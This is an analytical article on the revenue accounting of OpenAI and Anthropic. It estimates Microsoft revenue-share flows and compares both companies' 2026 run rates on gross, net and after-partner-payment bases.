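The most detailed evidence on OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft comes from internal documents obtained by Ed Zitron, an AI industry critic. According to *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* (Where's Your Ed At), Microsoft received $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $454.7 million in the first half.

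These payments look too small to be 20% of OpenAI's reported revenue. If they were 20%, the company's revenue was only about $2.5 billion in 2024, compared with the $3.7 billion reported in the press, and about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, compared with a reported $4.3 billion. Zitron found the mismatch concerning and treated the lower figures as minimums.

The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, offers a likely explanation. Microsoft was sending OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Bing and Azure's OpenAI service, and the leaked amounts were what remained after subtracting those payments. Neither company has confirmed the figures.

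If that explanation is right, the leak can be used to estimate how much Microsoft was paying OpenAI. Call Microsoft's payments M. OpenAI's total revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, so its own sales were $3.7 billion minus M. It owed Microsoft 20% of those sales and received M in return:

- 0.2 × ($3.7 billion − M) − M = $0.494 billion
- M = about $0.2 billion

| Period | OpenAI's revenue | Leaked payments to Microsoft | Estimated payments from Microsoft | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
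|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $494 million | $205 million | 5.5% |
| First half of 2025 | $4.3 billion | $455 million | $338 million | 7.9% |

The 2024 estimate agrees well with an independent report. In mid-2024, The Information found that OpenAI's cut of Azure sales made up 5% of its $3.4 billion in annualized revenue. The estimate should be slightly higher because it also includes Bing.

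OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron later obtained, also support this explanation. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Where's Your Ed At) gives revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024, the figure his earlier calculation had called into question. The *Financial Times* verified the documents, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). So the press had reported OpenAI's revenue correctly, and the leaked payments were low for another reason.

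At a 20% share, payments of $338 million mean that Microsoft had about $1.7 billion of relevant sales in the first half of 2025. The estimate assumes that both percentages were exactly 20%, that they applied to all the sales in question, and that the payments in each period matched that period's sales. A delay of a few months between sales and payments would skew the estimate, because both businesses were growing quickly.

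These estimates suggest that the Microsoft payments OpenAI lost in April were worth roughly $2 billion a year. That is their share of OpenAI's $25 billion run rate in February if they still made up about 8% of its revenue in early 2026.

By ending Microsoft's payments, the new contract may also explain part of the apparent slowdown in OpenAI's growth that spring. If those payments made up 8% of first-quarter revenue and continued at the same rate until April 27, second-quarter growth without them would have been 25% instead of 18%. Revenue excluding the payments would have risen from about $5.2 billion to $6.6 billion. This estimate is rough because the 8% figure is from a year earlier.

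### What Microsoft's filings add

Microsoft reports its total revenue from OpenAI but doesn't separate the revenue share from other sales. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), puts the total at $24.1 billion for the year to June 30, 2026, "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments".

The revenue share was probably a small part of that. OpenAI recorded about $21 billion of revenue over the same 12 months, so a 20% share would be at most $4.2 billion, and less after excluding income from Microsoft. The remaining $20 billion or so was presumably mostly for computing. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services over time.

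Microsoft reported $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI's own revenue for that quarter was, coincidentally, also about $10 billion. A 20% share of OpenAI's sales would be about $2 billion, so the other $8 billion would have come from what Microsoft sold to OpenAI.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on June 30, about three months of Microsoft's average revenue from OpenAI that year. Some of this could be revenue share that OpenAI may pay later under the October 2025 terms, or all of it could be ordinary computing bills that were not yet due.

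The annual report also includes OpenAI figures that are unrelated to either company's sales. Microsoft had provided $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it promised to invest in OpenAI, and it recorded $6.5 billion in net gains on that investment during the year, mainly because of OpenAI's restructuring.

### How much the cap could save

OpenAI and Microsoft didn't announce the size of the cap on Microsoft's revenue share. The Information reported it as $38 billion, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. The article also gives an estimate that OpenAI could save $97 billion through 2030.

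The $97 billion saving depends on very fast growth. Without the $38 billion cap, OpenAI would have paid $135 billion, which is 20% of $675 billion in sales by the end of 2030.

Suppose instead that OpenAI's revenue is $35 billion in 2026 and then stays at $50 billion a year, its current pace. If the cap covers payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would owe $7 billion for 2026 and $10 billion a year from 2027 through 2030, or $47 billion in total, without a cap. The cap would save it only $9 billion, and OpenAI would not reach it until early 2030. If sales grow faster, OpenAI will reach the cap sooner, and its profit on each direct sale will rise from that point with no change in reported revenue.

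## What happens when both companies are put on one basis

An analyst can compare the two companies on one basis by either subtracting the partners' cut from Anthropic's revenue or adding the uncounted part of partner sales to OpenAI's. Anthropic's accounts contain most of the figures for the first method. The second requires knowing how much Microsoft earns from selling OpenAI's models, which neither Microsoft nor OpenAI publishes.

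### The conversions in symbols

Let R be Anthropic's reported revenue, s the fraction of it that comes through cloud partners, and f the fraction of those sales that the partners keep.

- Anthropic net = R − partner fees = R × (1 − s × f)

In the first half of 2026, s was about 0.48 and f about 0.35. Their product is about 17%, so $100 of reported revenue becomes about $83.

R is again reported revenue, this time OpenAI's. P is what customers spend on OpenAI's models through partners whose sales it reports net, and k is the fraction of P that OpenAI receives and counts as revenue.

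- OpenAI gross = R + (1 − k) × P

On Azure, k was 0.2 until April 2026. It has been zero since Microsoft stopped its payments, so all of P is now missing.

The unknowns on Anthropic's side are fairly small. Its s and f are six-month averages, and either could have differed in the four weeks that a run rate covers. On OpenAI's side, P is unknown, and so is the treatment of sales through Amazon. Before April, an outsider who knew OpenAI's income from Azure could multiply it by five to estimate Azure sales. Now OpenAI's revenue includes nothing from Azure sales, so even its full accounts would not show them.

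A third basis subtracts every share of sales that the companies pay to partners, including the 20% that OpenAI owes Microsoft on sales Microsoft had no part in.

- OpenAI after partner payments = R − 0.2 × direct sales

For Anthropic, this is the same as the net figure. It is closer to what each company has left to pay for computing and staff, though it isn't revenue under the accounting rules for either.

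Even on a net basis, a dollar of partner revenue doesn't yield the same profit for both companies. Anthropic still has to pay for computing out of its share of an Amazon sale, while the 20 cents OpenAI received from each dollar of Azure sales was probably nearly all profit.

### How much net reporting would take off Anthropic's revenue

Before the prospectus became public, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower the company's revenue by about 6% to 10%. That would cut July's run rate of $65 billion by $4 billion to $6.5 billion, leaving Anthropic roughly $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI's $40 billion. The first-half accounts suggest a reduction of 17%, which would lower Anthropic's run rate by $11 billion and shrink its lead to $14 billion.

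The source probably used 2025 figures. Partner fees were just under 8% of revenue that year, in the middle of the source's range. That share doubled in the first half of 2026, but few people could have known this before the prospectus came out.

Consultancies and resellers probably receive too little of the fees to explain the difference. The source may have expected only some of the cloud contracts to switch to net reporting, which would remove only some of the fees from revenue. The rate may also have fallen over the summer, if partners share in profits and Anthropic's computing became more expensive. For dates without published fees, a range of 6% to 17% is reasonable, with better evidence for the upper end.

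### OpenAI's $8 billion claim

OpenAI made a larger claim in April. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in the memo about Amazon that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high, as Fortune (2026) reported on April 14. The Verge had obtained the memo, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. The $8 billion was OpenAI's own estimate. The Decoder reports that it referred to the $30 billion run rate Anthropic had just announced, so the alleged overstatement was about 27% of that figure.

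If 48% of Anthropic's sales went through partners, the partners would have had to keep about 56 cents of each dollar of those sales to produce Dresser's estimate. They kept about 35 cents on average in the first half of the year, which implies an overstatement of $5 billion. So Dresser was right that the effect ran to billions of dollars, but the estimate was probably about $3 billion too high. OpenAI's analysts may also have deducted what Anthropic spends on running Claude for those customers, but OpenAI hasn't published the calculation.

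The $3 billion difference mattered in April because the two companies were close. Subtracting $8 billion leaves Anthropic with $22 billion, behind the $25 billion that OpenAI had passed at the end of February, while subtracting $5 billion leaves them about level.

Dresser also wrote that OpenAI's net treatment of its Microsoft share was closer to the standards it would face as a public company. The accounting rule does not favor net over gross reporting. Anthropic responded that it is the principal in these sales, and it has since gone public with gross figures.

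### How $70 billion became $50 billion

The same accounting difference moved share prices in the autumn. On September 29, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and was nearing $70 billion. Reports six weeks earlier had put the figure at $40 billion, so OpenAI appeared to have caught up with Anthropic.

On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. American technology shares, already falling that day, fell faster after the report. The Nasdaq closed down 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

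| | Fall on October 8 |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave (rents out AI computing) | 8% |
| Oracle (has large contracts with OpenAI) | 5.5% |
| Intel | 5.3% |
| AMD, Broadcom | about 4% each |
| Nvidia | 2.9% |
| S&P 500 index | 0.5% |

Technology futures recovered the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026). On the same day, Bloomberg reported OpenAI's year-end target of $70 billion.

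Within hours of the first report, people familiar with the figures told several news organizations that the higher number included partners' gross sales in an attempt to match Anthropic's method. If so, the definition had changed but customers were spending as much as before. The fall may still have been rational. Oracle and CoreWeave depend on AI companies being able to pay for computing, and OpenAI can't pay them with money that Microsoft keeps, so an investor who had taken the $70 billion for OpenAI's own revenue did learn something important. Mark Luschini, an investment strategist, complained that it is hard to invest when such an important company is partly a black box.

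Shares fell again in early December for a different reason. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) links that sell-off to OpenAI's run rate, which had barely moved in two months. This time both the forecast and the result appear to have been calculated on OpenAI's own basis.

### When the higher figure appeared, and who produced it

Wheatley gives the higher figure as $68 billion and dates it to August, two months before the *Financial Times* report, but that date is almost certainly wrong. The article Wheatley links to, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026), covers second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. Reports in August put the run rate just above $40 billion. The figure near $70 billion was for September, and Mills first reported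 it on September 29.

Accounts conflict on where the figure came from. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, says that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. A source told CNN that it didn't come from OpenAI. Dina cites a third account, from The Information, that one investor estimated the figure after Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said the run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September. These accounts are compatible if Friar gave only the growth rate at the event and the investor used it to estimate the figure.

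The investor may have multiplied August's $40 billion by 1.7, which gives $68 billion. But part of that 70% growth had already happened by August. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that month that OpenAI's run rate had risen 35% in the quarter to date, to just over $40 billion. The run rate was therefore about $30 billion at the end of June, and 70% growth from there gives about $50 billion. If so, the missing $20 billion came from counting several weeks of growth twice, not from partner sales.

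Some evidence suggests that the August figure was already on a wider basis. A source told The Information that the figure included revenue from Azure that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. In *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a Chinese account of the episode, 鲍 reports that OpenAI's later documents put the end-of-July figure at about $30 billion instead of $40 billion. If the August figure included the full value of Azure sales, multiplying it by 1.7 would give a true gross figure for September. However, the source mentioned only the money OpenAI used to receive, perhaps $2 billion a year, which is too little to explain a $10 billion difference.

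OpenAI's recorded revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter supports $50 billion as its annualized revenue on its own basis. A steady climb from $29 billion to $50 billion over the quarter would have produced about $9.7 billion of revenue, while a climb from $41 billion to $70 billion would have produced about $13.6 billion.

### What the difference implies about partner sales

If the explanation given to reporters is correct, the $18 billion to $20 billion is the part of partner sales that OpenAI leaves out. Dividing it by 1 − k then gives the partners' total sales.

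| OpenAI's share of partner sales (k) | Partner sales per year | Part already in OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $22.5–25 billion | $4.5–5 billion |
| 0% | $18–20 billion | none |

The 20% assumption uses the terms from before April. The second row should be right for Azure sales in September, unless whoever made the estimate was still using the old terms.

Sales through Amazon could also explain part of the difference and would change the result a great deal. If Amazon keeps 20% and OpenAI counts the other 80% as revenue, every missing $1 billion would mean $5 billion in sales through Amazon.

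Azure sales of this size are possible. The leaked revenue-share payments imply that Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's technology equaled about 29% of OpenAI's own direct sales in 2024 and 43% in the first half of 2025. The 5% of revenue that The Information reported for mid-2024 implies a ratio of 26%. Applied to $50 billion of direct sales, these ratios give Azure sales of $13 billion to $21 billion, and the investors' figure is in the upper half of that range. However, the ratios are old, those from the leak include Bing, and some Azure customers may have moved to OpenAI's own service since April.

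### February and September on three bases

The comparison that started in March used run rates from the end of February, $25 billion for OpenAI, as reported by Muppidi, in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*, and $19 billion for Anthropic. For the end of September, the figures are about $50 billion for OpenAI and about $71 billion for Anthropic, by Ehsan's account of its filing. The conversions rest on these assumptions:

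- Anthropic's partner fees are 6% to 17% of its revenue on both dates.
- In February, OpenAI's income from Azure is 5% to 8% of its revenue and represents 20% of Azure sales.
- In September, OpenAI receives nothing from Azure, and Azure sales equal 26% to 43% of its direct sales.
- OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of all its direct sales and has not reached the cap on those payments.
- Sales of OpenAI's models through Amazon are too small to matter, or OpenAI already counts them in full.

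| Date and basis | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, both gross | $30–33 billion | $19 billion | OpenAI, by $11–14 billion |
| February, both net | $25 billion | $16–18 billion | OpenAI, by $7–9 billion |
| February, after partner payments | about $20 billion | $16–18 billion | OpenAI, by $2–5 billion |
| September, both gross | $63–71 billion | $71 billion | Anthropic, by up to $8 billion |
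| September, both net | $50 billion | $59–67 billion | Anthropic, by $9–17 billion |
| September, after partner payments | $40 billion | $59–67 billion | Anthropic, by $19–27 billion |

The choice of basis changes the size of the lead but not who was ahead on either date, except that the companies may have been level in September on a gross basis. Anthropic's lead that month could have been anything from almost nothing to $27 billion. Gross reporting favors OpenAI because it adds Azure sales from which OpenAI now earns nothing. Subtracting all partner payments favors Anthropic because OpenAI owes Microsoft a share even of ChatGPT subscription revenue.

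The net comparison is the most robust of the three for September. Even if 27% of Anthropic's revenue had to be subtracted, as OpenAI estimated in April, Anthropic would still have had $52 billion. The gross comparison is the weakest because it depends on old ratios between Azure sales and OpenAI's own sales.

OpenAI's figure after partner payments depends on the unconfirmed 20% share. But even if OpenAI had paid its partners nothing, its figure would be $50 billion, and Anthropic would still be ahead.

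Anthropic recorded more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter, although their run rates were nearly tied at the end of September. Anthropic recorded $17 billion. OpenAI recorded $10 billion, which would rise to between $12.6 billion and $14.3 billion with Azure sales added at the same ratios. The run rates were close because OpenAI grew rapidly late in the quarter. By October 31, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's had hardly changed, so Anthropic was at least $10 billion ahead even with both on a gross basis.

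### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

Anthropic passed OpenAI between mid-March and late April 2026 on every basis. Its run rate rose from $19 billion to $30 billion in about five weeks and exceeded $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's stayed near $26 billion. Assuming steady growth between the announced figures gives these approximate dates:

| Basis | Anthropic passes OpenAI |
|---|---|
| After partner payments | mid- to late March |
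| Figures as each company reports them | late March |
| Both net | late March to mid-April |
| Both gross | first three weeks of April |

Anthropic was growing so fast that a difference of several billion dollars moved the date by only a few weeks. Dresser's memo about the $8 billion came out in the middle of this period, when either company could still be the bigger one, depending on the method.

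Quarterly revenue confirms the change. OpenAI was about $1 billion ahead of Anthropic in the first quarter and nearly $5 billion behind in the second. Deducting 17% from Anthropic's second-quarter revenue leaves about $9.6 billion, and adding Azure sales to OpenAI's revenue would bring it to at most about the same amount. OpenAI would therefore not be clearly ahead even if its gross revenue were compared with Anthropic's net revenue.

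Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's sooner than past growth had suggested. Epoch AI had fitted steady growth rates to both companies' run rates, 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times for Anthropic, and estimated that they would meet at about $43 billion in August 2026, with a range from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in a quarter, as You and Bye noted in August, and passed OpenAI at about $26 billion. Epoch's data combine company disclosures and press reports, so the forecast compared Anthropic's gross figures with OpenAI's partly net ones. Correcting for that would have moved the date much less than Anthropic's acceleration did.

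### Why nobody outside can do the conversion exactly

In October, investors tried to put the two companies on one basis but concluded that they didn't have enough information to convert the figures accurately, according to 董's summary of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's prospectus has since reduced the uncertainty about its own figures. Knowing Anthropic's fees for the four weeks used to calculate a given run rate would remove most of the uncertainty that remains.

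OpenAI's gross revenue is no clearer than it was in October. Calculating it exactly requires knowing Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, excluding Bing and Microsoft's own products, and how OpenAI counts sales through each of its other partners. OpenAI's prospectus should explain how it counts those sales, but it may not include the Azure figure, because that revenue is Microsoft's and SEC rules would make it risky for OpenAI to present it as its own.
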